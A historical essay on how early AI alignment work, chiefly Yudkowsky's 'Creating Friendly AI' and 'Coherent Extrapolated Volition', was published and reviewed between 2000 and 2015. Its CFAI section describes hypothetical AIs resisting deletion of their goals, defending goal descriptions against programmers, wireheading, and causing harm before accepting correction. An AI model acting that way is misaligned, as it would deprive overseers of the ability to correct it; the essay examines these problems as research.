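# How early AI alignment work was published, 2000 to 2015: institute reports, rationalist blogs and the few refereed papers

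## The organisation, its channels and what refereeing means

AI alignment is the problem of making an advanced AI system pursue the aims people want it to pursue. From 2000 to 2015, much of the writing on it came from one small American nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The institute used "singularity" to mean the creation, through technology, of an intelligence greater than human intelligence. No university backed the institute, and its researchers put most of their work on its website and on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. They sent a smaller part to journals, conferences and academic books.

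### Friendly AI and the intelligence explosion

"Friendly AI" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term. He co-founded the institute and did much of its early research. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term to an AI that acts benevolently, and tried to work out how to design one. An AI that rewrites its own code could change its goals by accident or as a side effect of some other improvement, so a Friendly AI also has to keep its goals through every revision. MIRI (2013) describes it as "a stably self-improving AI with humane values". The capital F distinguishes this technical sense from ordinary friendliness, such as a chatbot's pleasant manners.

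The statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task will also outdo them at designing machines. It can then build a better machine, which can build a better one again. The speed of this process depends on whether each step makes the next one easier. If the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings will take less than two years. If each doubling instead takes twice as long as the last, ten will take about a thousand years. Yudkowsky expected something nearer the fast case. The economist Robin Hanson thought it unlikely, and they debated it on a blog in late 2008. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The fast case explains why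 the institute insisted on Friendly AI, because if an AI's abilities outrun human control within months, nobody can correct its goals afterwards.

### From building an AI to mathematics

The institute began as a project to build such a machine. In *The Plan to Singularity*, dated 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed a "seed AI", a program that starts out less capable than a person but can redesign itself. He set a target date of 2010 but preferred 2005. He thought nanotechnology was the most likely thing to wipe out humanity, and that a superhuman AI had to arrive first. Open-source volunteers and a new software industry would do most of the work. A nonprofit would pay for the prototype, supply the legal and web infrastructure, and take tax-deductible gifts.

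Yudkowsky founded that nonprofit with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, as MIRI now puts it. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, dates the founding to 27 July 2000. Within weeks Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the plan obsolete, because he now thought that a small private team could build the seed AI without an industry around it. When someone on a mailing list asked him to choose between two purposes, one of them to "exercise a belief system", he rejected both, saying, "We're here to build the superintelligence." The exchange survives in a message from Atkins, who signed as the institute's director. The institute obtained tax-exempt status in April 2001, and the Foresight Institute carried Yudkowsky's announcement as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The announcement still gave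 the institute's long-term purpose as building the first superhuman AI, but also mentioned a newer activity, persuading other AI projects to take Friendly AI seriously.

The founders' confidence did not last. Some time between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. His memoir *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes how he looked back in late 2002 at his 1997 designs and concluded that they would have been lethal if they had worked, and that he was not ready to write code. This delayed the project to build an AI but did not end it. The institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004), reported that the design framework was close to completion and that the institute was recruiting programmers, with two team members confirmed. Work on the AI itself would wait until the theory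 of Friendliness was advanced enough to show that the project would benefit humanity.

That bulletin also shows the scale of the funding. Tyler Emerson, the new executive director, was looking for donors to match gifts of up to $10,000 towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The two largest gifts of March and April 2004 were $7,000 and $1,200, and five people gave between $10 and $150 a month. Larger sums came later from donors outside academic funding. In the winter of 2005–06 the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of donations, and his foundation had given $1,627,000 by the time it stopped, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, has given about as much, and Edwin Evans, the $7,000 donor of 2004, has given some $639,000. These last two totals run to April 2026 and include gifts made after 2015.

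From about 2006 the institute turned to argument and outreach. It held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006 and repeated it every year until 2012, while Yudkowsky wrote for the blogs. In 2007 it added creating a research community to the purpose declared on its tax forms. It still funded some software work, making a grant in 2008 to OpenCog, an open-source AI project under Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research. It later lost interest in the project, and Goertzel left the post in 2010. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that examined MIRI in 2016, similarly described the period as several years spent mainly on explaining the problem through public writing, the Summit and efforts to influence intellectuals.

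The institute turned to mathematics around the time it changed its name. Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to rename itself so that people would stop confusing the two. It wanted a general name because, according to MIRI (2013), researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". A second spin-off, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the training courses in reasoning, which left the institute with research. In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would put less effort into outreach and most of its research effort into the mathematics of Friendly AI. Two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, had begun to do outreach with a prestige that MIRI could not match. Mathematics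 also had an advantage with academics, because a mathematician can take up a clearly stated problem without accepting the assumptions behind strategic work on AI risk, which many researchers do not share. As an example, MIRI cited a draft result on its blog, on which Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented within hours.

MIRI's *2013 in Review* estimated that the institute produced roughly as much public research on Friendly AI that year as in all earlier years combined. The estimate was based on Yudkowsky's idea of what counts as Friendly AI research, which excludes much of the institute's earlier writing. The mathematical programme was later called "agent foundations".

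### Where the writing appeared

The oldest channel, the Extropians mailing list, predates the institute. It belonged to the Extropy Institute, a group of enthusiasts for life extension, space settlement and machine intelligence, and its subscribers argued about these subjects by email through the 1990s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky all took part. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a recent searchable archive, at first covered about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. It now also includes the list's successor, for a total of about 256,000 messages from 20 years. Hanson saved fifteen posts from two weeks in September 1998 as *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), and the first discusses whether people could understand a superhuman mind at all.

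Yudkowsky also used the list to publish. His message of 1 January 2000, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, consisted of a link to the document, a short summary and a table of contents. He had started his own list in March 1999 for people who wanted to bring the singularity about, and another, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), began on 6 February 2000. SL4 had a moderator and a narrower purpose. In a 2002 notice, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky called it a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, and asked for advanced topics instead of the basics again. Keeping discussion on topic was a kind of selection, but no specialist checked messages for errors before they went out.

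The institute's website was up by mid-September 2000. It held the long documents, including "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) and "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), and later the shorter papers. The site's domain name changed in 2012 and again in 2013, so an old citation may point to an address that no longer works. The oldest surviving post on the institute's own blog dates from July 2007.

Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky used it for most of the Sequences, his long series of linked posts on rationality, philosophy and AI. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong and seeded it with those posts. Any member could write there, and readers voted posts and comments up or down. LessWrong mattered to the institute for staffing as well as for argument, because many participants in the institute's visiting fellows programme had first come across the institute there.

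The first numbered technical report in MIRI's list of its publications is Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", report 2013–1. MIRI labels most earlier self-published papers in the list "working paper" and credits them to MIRI, even those published before it adopted that name. The last channel, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, opened in November 2014 as a public site for discussing the mathematical work.

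None of these channels replaced the one before it, and a text could pass through several. Yudkowsky announced a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" on SL4 in April 2002, and Springer published the paper in an academic book five years later.

### What refereeing filters

In peer review, or refereeing, an editor chooses experts to read a work before deciding whether to publish it. How much the experts filter out varies a good deal by type of venue.

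A journal's editor first rejects plainly unsuitable papers, often a large share of submissions. Two or three specialists, called referees, then read each remaining paper and report on its errors, its gaps and any earlier work the author has missed. Most papers that pass this stage go back to the author for changes, and the referees may then read them again, sometimes twice. Publication commonly takes a year from submission. The slow process is useful because the author has to answer the referees' objections.

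Computer scientists rely heavily on conferences, and a paper at a leading one can count for as much as a journal article. A programme committee receives all submissions by one deadline, assigns about three reviewers to each, and decides within a few months. Authors can often reply to the reviews but seldom have time for a real revision, so a paper with a fixable flaw may miss that year's conference. Leading conferences accept perhaps a fifth to a quarter of submissions, while small specialist ones often accept a far larger share. Luck plays a part near the borderline. In 2014 the programme chairs of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of these papers, and each rejected more than half of what the other had accepted.

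Workshops are smaller meetings, usually attached to a conference. Their organisers want discussion of unfinished work. They review submissions lightly, often for relevance and basic competence, and accept a good share of them. A workshop paper at a famous conference has therefore not passed that conference's main review. "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues on AI systems that let people correct them, appeared at a workshop of the AAAI conference, one of the largest in AI.

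Most of the selection for an edited volume happens before anyone has written a chapter. The editors invite people whose views they want in the book, the publisher may send the proposal or the manuscript to outside readers, and the editors comment on the drafts. Some editors send every chapter to referees or ask the contributors to review one another. Others do neither, and readers can rarely tell which from the printed book. Editors seldom reject an invited chapter outright. Publication by a well-known press is therefore evidence that the editors and publisher thought the book worthwhile, but weaker evidence about any one chapter.

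Even strict referees seldom rerun an experiment or check every line of a long proof. They also judge by the standards of their own field, so a paper that belongs to no field is hard to get published, however good it is.

Other papers come out with no outside refereeing. A technical report is a numbered paper in a series that an institute publishes itself. A working paper has no number and may be little more than a draft. A preprint is a paper that its author posts publicly, often on the server arXiv, before refereeing or without it. arXiv's moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but they do not referee it.

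It was normal for a research group to issue its own reports. University computer science departments had done so for decades, to establish priority and to get results to colleagues sooner than a journal could. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman first described their RSA encryption method in a 1977 MIT technical memo, then in the journal *Communications of the ACM* in February 1978. Other work remained in report form. The fullest early account of PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine, is still a Stanford technical report. A report number is therefore a poor guide to quality, and it is more useful to check whether a refereed version came later.

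Some of MIRI's reports later appeared in journals or conference proceedings. Report 2013–2, a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of proposals for handling AI risk, came out in the journal *Physica Scripta* in 2014. "Toward Idealized Decision Theory", report 2014–7, appeared in the proceedings of a 2015 conference, abridged and under another title. MIRI lists no journal or conference version of "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", the first report in the series. In 2015 the journal *AI & Society* published a 2013 report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford that modelled a race to build AI.

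## The self-published treatises of 2001 to 2004

The institute's longest early documents, written by Yudkowsky, went straight onto its website without peer review. "Creating Friendly AI" (CFAI, 2001) runs to 278 pages in the PDF that MIRI later made of it, and "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (CEV, 2004) runs to 37. Nobody could reject these texts, shorten them or require changes, so they show how an author used that freedom.

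### From "Coding a Transhuman AI" to "Creating Friendly AI"

CFAI grew out of "Coding a Transhuman AI", Yudkowsky's earlier guide to designing an AI that could improve itself. In September 1998 the Extropians were discussing Vernor Vinge's idea of a technological singularity. The philosopher Max More was certain that human-level AI would come, but doubted that it would immediately lead to something vastly cleverer. In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, because it depended on questions of AI and cognitive science that have answers. Trying to answer it had led him to write the guide.

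Yudkowsky announced a first version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* on 7 September 1998, calling it a "fairly massive tome" of 210 kilobytes, about half finished. One of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", and its table of contents covered "implemented sections only". Version 2.0a followed in May 2000. "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," Yudkowsky told the mailing list, and he asked subscribers to tell their friends. In a calmer notice on the Foresight Institute's website, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he offered the paper "for review" and said that extensions and revisions would follow.

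Readers began reviewing the document within days. It proposed a "codic cortex", a component that would perceive computer code much as the brain's visual cortex perceives a scene. Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, asked whether this was any more than an optimising compiler, a standard tool that tidies code without understanding its purpose. Fabulich (2000), in *Re: SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, answered that such a component could do part of the work if the rest of the mind gave it something to do. Leitl (2000), in the same thread, objected that evolutionary methods often beat human programmers on small problems, though he granted that they did not yet scale to complex ones. Finney then repeated his question because the document was "not very clear". Brown (2000) thought none of the answers so far had been very informative and offered his own. Six days after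 the release, the document's author, Yudkowsky, replied in *What is a codic cortex?* (2000). He explained that the component would notice low-level features of code and build up from them to high-level ones, but would not turn goals into designs.

This was competent criticism, and it came far sooner than a journal review would have. Finney asked a question that a good referee would have asked. But the answer went to the mailing list, so later readers of the document would miss it unless the author also revised the text, which nobody could require him to do.

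In September 2000 Yudkowsky paused work on the document to write what he called "a small subpaper" on Friendly AI, which took eight months. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), he told the Extropians on 18 April that the subpaper ran to 740 kilobytes, against 360 for the rest of the document. He called this an "open commentary" version, for academics and futurists to discuss before the official launch. He also asked readers to check the list of frequently asked questions before commenting, because he might already have answered their point. He had drawn those questions from years of mailing-list argument, so earlier debates served as a first round of review in which he judged for himself which objections he had met.

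The version history at the back of CFAI gives some idea of what the open commentary changed. Version 1.0 came out on 15 June 2001, 58 days after the announcement, and by then the text had grown by about a fifth. In May Yudkowsky had split the parent document in two, which made CFAI a separate work. The only entry that mentions readers' suggestions, dated six days after the release, records "minor suggested bugfixes". The larger changes of June were additions and rearrangements, and the entries credit nobody for them. Readers may have prompted some of these changes, but the history records no objection that made him withdraw an argument. Version 1.0 opened with praise from Ben Goertzel and from K. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist who chaired the Foresight Institute. Newcomers could see from this that people of standing liked the work, but not whether anyone had checked it carefully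 for mistakes.

### Human motives and machine motives

CFAI's argument starts with a warning against reading human motives into machines. A person punched on the nose gets ready to hit back before thinking about it. Yudkowsky asked what an AI would do if nobody had built in that reflex. A very young system might note an unpleasant event and stand somewhere else next time. A more experienced one could work out that the attacker meant to do damage, then try to block the fist, change the attacker's decision or remove the motive behind it. Hitting back would not be an obvious choice, since hurting the attacker achieves nothing in itself. It helps only because people are less likely to hit someone who hits back, and evolution has made that policy an instinct in humans.

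Yudkowsky made a similar argument about the self. An AI that controls a city's traffic might need 512 gigabytes of memory to do it well. If someone who hates the machine pulls out one gigabyte, the loss interferes with the goal of reducing congestion, but nothing in the design has to mark it as an attack on "me". The machine would have to work out that category, which people have from birth. Yudkowsky also treated selfishness, self-serving beliefs and political rebellion as products of human evolution that a designer would not get by accident.

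A machine without hatred can still be dangerous. If his traffic controller's only goal were to keep cars moving, it might run over pedestrians because nothing in that goal marked this as bad. He concluded that designers should stop thinking of the AI as a prisoner to restrain, which he called the "adversarial attitude", and should build a system that has the right goals from the start.

The case rests on thought experiments and evolutionary psychology, with no program to test it on. It also depends on the difference between knowing that people retaliate and being disposed to retaliate. Yudkowsky noted that a real AI would have read the internet and found countless hints that people punch back, but he thought these would give it information, not a motive. That difference is smaller in a system that learns its behaviour by imitating human text.

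### Goals as beliefs that can be wrong

Yudkowsky distinguished "supergoals", which a system wants for their own sake, from "subgoals", which it wants because they lead to something else. A system easily gives up a subgoal when new evidence shows that it does not help, but supergoals are harder to change. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and its programmer wants to delete one. If the AI allows the deletion, its future self will pursue only the other two. Judged by the goals it has now, that is a loss, so it resists. The same happens with any goal that a system takes to be correct by definition.

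His remedy was "external reference semantics", under which the system treats its supergoals as a hypothesis about something outside itself. He compared three ways in which an AI might represent its aim:

- It may aim at whatever it has stored under the label "Friendliness". It can then succeed by storing something easier there, a failure he called wireheading, after science-fiction characters who wire up their own pleasure centres.
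- It may aim at the stored description itself. It then has no reason to cheat, but it will defend the description against its own programmers.
- It may aim at a real thing that the description only approximates. Changing the description then gains it nothing, and a correction from the programmers is useful information.

CFAI uses four short dialogues to illustrate why simpler patches fail. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the first, the AI has fixed goals and ignores the programmer's protests. In the second, it has been patched to value the programmer's satisfaction, so it offers to rewire his brain to maximize it. In the third, it has a better goal system and accepts the correction, but only after transforming the American Midwest. In the fourth, it has learned to ask first, because asking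 takes ten seconds and a mistake could mean losing the Midwest.

The treatment of a programmer's error can be worked through with numbers. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where one faction insists on driving on the right and the other on the left, though both want fewer accidents. Suppose that the left is in fact safer, and that a programmer wrongly tells a traffic AI that sending cars to the right is Friendly. His illustrative figures for such statements start from 100,000 possible worlds. The action is Friendly in 90,000 of them, and in 72,000 of those the programmer approves it. In the remaining 10,000 the action is unFriendly, and the programmer approves it by mistake in 100. On reading the approval, the AI keeps only the worlds in which the programmer would have given it:

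P(Friendly, given approval) = 72,000 / (72,000 + 100) ≈ 99.86%

The AI therefore acts on the mistake, but it still allows a chance of about 1 in 720 that the programmer was wrong.

The programmer then sees the accident figures and types that driving on the right is unFriendly. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer condemns an action in 9 of the 90,000 worlds where it is Friendly and in 9,000 of the 10,000 where it is not, so a condemnation is 9,000 times more likely if the action is unFriendly. If the AI treats the two statements as independent evidence, the odds that driving on the right is Friendly fall from 720 to 1 to about 1 to 12.5, a probability of about 7%. An AI that was certain of its goals would have had no probability to lower. The two statements are not really independent, because they come from the same person. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to understand that a programmer can make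 a mistake and then correct it, so that the later statement counts for more.

The same uncertainty gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description doesn't change most choices, because it affects every option equally, but it does count against an action that would cut the AI off from its programmers, since the AI could then no longer learn what it had got wrong.

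Yudkowsky acknowledged the limits of the scheme. Calling a number a probability does not make it one, and if only keystrokes change it, the AI may come to value the keystrokes. The AI also has to trust that the programmers are reliable, and at first its only reason is that they told it to. If it later reads about human nature and finds a 0.2% chance that they are deluded about themselves, no assurance from them can raise its confidence above 99.8%. A deliberate lie would do more harm, because it could discredit everything they had told the AI. He therefore warned programmers never to overstate their confidence, even about rules they badly wanted the AI to keep.

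### Learning the reasons behind the rules

If a system records only moral verdicts, each mistake remains until someone notices it. "Shaper/anchor semantics" was meant to let the system learn the reasons for the verdicts too. A shaper is anything that produces a moral judgement or influences another shaper. Suppose someone proposes that the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P should count for half. Most people would refuse because they believe in moral equality, and that belief rests on a general habit of demanding a reason for any exception. An AI that had learned both the belief and the habit could reject the proposal without having heard it before.

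The AI could also correct the driving error without waiting for the programmer. It would trace the instruction to a wish to prevent accidents and a false belief about which side is safer, then keep the wish, replace the belief and send the cars to the left. An "anchor" covers cases where the programmers feel sure of a judgement but cannot fully explain why. If their stated reason turns out to be wrong, the AI looks for a better one before it considers dropping the judgement.

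The plan's weakness is that the AI might not learn to work out people's real reasons in time. Yudkowsky expected a young AI to be bad at this difficult task, and he conceded that the skill might still be basically useless when the AI first became able to improve itself very rapidly, which is when its programmers would most need it.

The last layer deals with mistakes in the design itself. The April version of CFAI called it "causal rewrite semantics" and version 1.0 called it "causal validity semantics". Someone who means to type "friendly" and sees "frq" on the screen deletes the q, because they typed it by mistake. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to look at its own code in the same way. A bug, or even a wrong theory of Friendliness, is a slip between what the programmers were trying to do and what they built. The AI should correct such mistakes, including any in CFAI, by rewriting itself as the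 programmers ought to have written it.

This rests on the rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. Yudkowsky saw that the rule undermines itself if followed far enough, because the chain of causes behind any AI goes back to a time before life, when nothing was valid or invalid. He replied that a rule that removes all values also removes any reason to apply it, and that the AI should instead judge each part of its values by the whole, as people do. He admitted to being "still slightly shaky" on some of this, and called his conclusion very tentative. A philosopher acting as referee would probably have questioned this argument. The regress of justification is an old problem, and coherentism, which judges each belief by the whole system, is a standard reply. CFAI's reference list includes no philosophical work on either.

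### Regulation and Hibbard's critique

In the policy chapter, Yudkowsky predicted that more computing power would make an AI easier to build, until any good programmer could do it or someone did it by accident. The extra power would do nothing to make the AI Friendly, so delay would help careless builders more than careful ones. He judged each policy on that basis.

He marked regulation with a minus. He argued that legislators would choose rules that sound safe, such as unbreakable laws for robots, and that no court could check whether a team really understood Friendliness. He compared this to a law requiring well-organised code, which would produce code that only looks well organised. He preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be the likeliest to get Friendliness right. He also gave a minus to "relinquishment", computer scientist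 Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up dangerous technologies, because no one could enforce it everywhere. He gave the plus to "selective support", which means speeding up the technology one prefers. In practice this meant supporting the Singularity Institute, and the preface told readers how to donate. A journal might have asked him to state his interest in the institute next to the recommendation.

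The institute released version 1.0 together with the "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI", a set of design recommendations for other AI projects. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, answered both documents on 9 May 2003 in a message to SL4 and another mailing list. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), he mainly complained that they ignored politics. He expected that individual researchers might have the key ideas, but that corporations and governments would own the largest machines and give those machines their own aims of profit or power. He thought only a public movement could force these organisations to protect everyone's interests, through laws and an agency to monitor AI development.

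Hibbard also objected that the Guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them strictly, so a company could interpret them to suit itself. CFAI defined Friendliness by what people share once their individual beliefs and memories are set aside, including abilities and emotions that vary only in strength. He objected that an AI could work this out only once it was superintelligent, and that until then its programmers could teach it any values they liked. He also thought that Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities shown above, was too narrow a model of intelligence unless combined with learning from sensory experience and reward.

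The political disagreement depends on which failure one expects first. Yudkowsky believed that almost every AI project would lose control of its machine, in which case it would hardly matter whose values the owners intended to give it. Hibbard's question about who the owners are is urgent if they can make a machine do what they want. He was right that the most powerful systems would belong to wealthy organisations, but this alone does not show that regulators could have written workable rules for them, which Yudkowsky doubted.

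The institute replied to Hibbard, and a lively debate followed. Someone argued that the Guidelines concerned minds that derive their own values, and Hibbard responded that values can only come from other values. Goertzel suspected that the two sides really disagreed about how fast the singularity would happen. The institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he wrote one. He still came away angry, accusing the institute of contempt for the democratic process and comparing the exchange to arguments he had had with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. No editor decided whether the replies had met his objections. MIRI's later edition of CFAI still contains the sentence Hibbard attacked, in which Yudkowsky predicts that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

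### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

A year later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) returned to the question of what a Friendly AI should aim for. He warned that a wrong answer could ruin humanity's future even if the engineering worked. His example was the story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people from death, pain and distress but disregard their liberty.

Yudkowsky's starting example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Working out his volition in this case takes one extra piece of information. To decide how to program a Friendly AI, Fred would first need years of education, and different possible versions of him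 would end up writing different programs.

CEV proposes that the AI work out what humanity as a whole would want, and gives several conditions for doing so. Four of them concern how to extrapolate people's wishes:

- They know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They think faster and better, and so find simpler ways to get what they want.
- They are closer to the people they wish they were. Fred may want to kill a man named Steve and say that Steve harms others. If his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing, his volition does not include the murder.
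- They have "grown up farther together", so that the AI also allows for what people learn from one another.

The rest concern what the AI does with the results. It acts where the extrapolations converge and people's wishes agree, and otherwise leaves options open. It also follows people's own wishes about which of their desires should count and whether it should replace the whole procedure with another.

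Yudkowsky used three rough measures to judge how far to trust an extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable it is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, the AI might extrapolate people so far that their future selves are alien to them, and find that these selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow. That would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying today's cheesecakes, but a poor reason to make people fill their lives with them.

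The proposal depends on people's wishes agreeing once the AI has extrapolated them. Yudkowsky thought that better information would settle many disputes, and that hatreds would cancel out while goodwill added up. These are hopes more than arguments. He accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case the AI should stop safely and not force an answer.

Yudkowsky also called it "a real possibility" that 80% of people would prove selfish and vote to exclude the rest. Christian Rovner, a reader whose questions he answered at the end of the paper, was uneasy that nothing ruled out such coercion. Yudkowsky refused to add a list of rights, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone. He offered a possible safeguard, a "Last Judge", who would be a person who looked at the predicted outcome and answered only yes or no. But he argued that any good future would horrify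 people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified the America of 1800. The Judge would therefore have to tell moral progress from disaster, and the paper gives no method for doing so.

CEV was out of date before Yudkowsky finished it. He wrote that it should last until late June 2004, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight", and then added that the insight had taken two days. He had confused CEV as a starting procedure, whose only task was to find out what should replace it, with CEV as a lasting arrangement for people to live under. His rules on how much agreement the AI needed now seemed to belong to the lasting arrangement, because a starting procedure that required compromise might never overcome its own faults. A journal would have required a rewrite, but he left the old rules in place, put the correction after them, and warned that he might drop the whole idea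 in 2005. Anyone who quotes those rules as the CEV proposal is quoting a version he corrected later in the same paper.

CEV was more specific than CFAI about what the programmers should aim for, which partly answered one of Hibbard's complaints. It did not answer his political complaint, because the project team still chose the starting procedure and only its own professional ethics restrained it. Yudkowsky also said he worried less about terrorists than about well-meaning researchers with millions in venture capital, since either group would probably destroy the world by mistake. Hibbard later added a note at the top of his 2003 page pointing to a separate critique of "Collective Volition", his name for CEV. The page links to the institute's response to his original critique but not to any response to the later one.

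### How self-publishing shaped the texts

CFAI changed constantly because it was first a set of linked web pages, which its author could revise in an afternoon. He numbered its versions like software. The revisions made it harder to cite because section numbers changed. The section on regulation was 4.4.2.1 in the April 2001 release, 4.2.1 when Hibbard quoted it two years later, and 6.2.1 in MIRI's PDF.

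CFAI's glossary takes up 46 pages, about a sixth of the PDF, and includes entries for "subgoal stomp", "wisdom tournament" and the pronouns "ve" and "ver" for AIs. Yudkowsky later explained that he had known the mathematics of his central problem but not the standard names, and so had "made up silly names" of his own. In standard terms, the problem is that an AI that maximises a fixed utility function will not let anyone change that function. Publishing the work himself did not create his habit of inventing names, but it meant there was no referee, the person most likely to correct it. A referee could have given him the standard terms in a line, and more specialists might then have recognised the problem.

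The reference list in MIRI's edition of CFAI has 20 entries. Six are fiction, and the only technical papers on AI are Yudkowsky's own companion paper and a 1983 article by Douglas Lenat. One entry gives an access date in November 2012, so someone added to the list after 2001, and the original may have relied on links instead. CEV has no reference list. There was little to cite on Friendly AI itself, but plenty on evolution, decision-making and moral philosophy. The two web pages that CFAI recommends on Friendly AI are an essay by J. Storrs Hall and a criticism of that essay.

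CEV also contains a price list, which no journal would have printed. Anyone who wanted to speculate on SL4 about what kind of world CEV would produce had to donate to the institute first: $10 for 48 hours, $200 for a year or $1,000 for a pass until the singularity. Pointing out problems and discussing the technical side remained free. Yudkowsky thought people argued about utopias because it was fun and got nothing done that way, and he could set this rule because SL4 was his own mailing list.

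This evidence cannot show how much influence the texts had. Yudkowsky himself saw the beginnings of CEV in his earlier work, so that link is secure, but links to other authors are harder to establish. For example, "The Off-Switch Game", a 2016 paper by researchers at Berkeley, showed mathematically that a robot uncertain about its goal can have a reason to let a person switch it off. The idea is close to CFAI's, but comparing the two texts cannot settle whether the researchers reached it through reading, through conversation or on their own. The threads and printed questions also cannot show how many people read the texts, because they name only the ten or so who responded and leave out everyone who read some or all of a text without responding. Later citations of CFAI and CEV are better evidence of readership.

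## Blog posts and long essay sequences as a research literature

From late 2006 Yudkowsky wrote mostly blog posts. He posted nearly every day for long stretches, first on Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, and finished the Sequences in April 2009. In April 2003 he had told the SL4 mailing list that he hoped to write a book on rationality to get the attention of the very able programmers the institute wanted, and Timelines presumes that this plan became the Sequences. MIRI's 2015 book edition contains 333 essays, about 600,000 words, and leaves out many of the original posts.

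Most posts made one point and took five or ten minutes to read. Many began with a "Followup to" line that listed the earlier posts a reader should know, then used their vocabulary without explaining it again. This let Yudkowsky build a long argument in small pieces and hear objections to one piece while writing the next. But a newcomer might have to read twenty earlier posts to understand a recent one.

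Readers responded in comments below each post. Overcoming Bias did not score comments, but on LessWrong the votes on a member's contributions added up to a score called "karma". New members had to earn a little karma from comments before they could post an article. The site moved high-scoring comments to the top of the page and hid those with very low scores. Because members voted after publication, karma affected what people noticed more than what was published.

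### How human values became "complex" and "fragile"

Blog posts published between November 2007 and January 2009 developed the claim that human values are complex and fragile. The claim was not presented at a conference until 2011.

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asked why natural selection, which favours only the spread of genes, produced people who use contraception and listen to Bach. Animals cannot work out that a child who eats fat in autumn is more likely to survive the winter, so they evolved brains that find fat rewarding, along with many other things that used to go with having descendants. When humans became able to plan, they planned for these rewards rather than for spreading their genes. Yudkowsky wrote that evolution's single goal had "splintered into a thousand shards of desire", and he argued that no simple formula would combine those desires again.

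Later that month, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he tried to show how hard it is to write such values down. He imagined an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until it gets the result its user specified. The user sets how likely a reset is for each outcome. If heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will come up tails 99% of the time. Suppose your mother is in a burning building, and you set the device to favour futures in which she is far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you then forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

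Each patch records one more of your judgements, and Yudkowsky argued that the list would be complete only when it contained your whole morality. He put this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which here is every judgement a person would make. He said this length was finite but not small, and gave no estimate. In a later restatement, *Complexity of value*, he took the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth wanting for their own sake and claimed that nobody could encode it in one page of Python. He admitted that nobody could settle this claim for certain without first establishing what makes something good.

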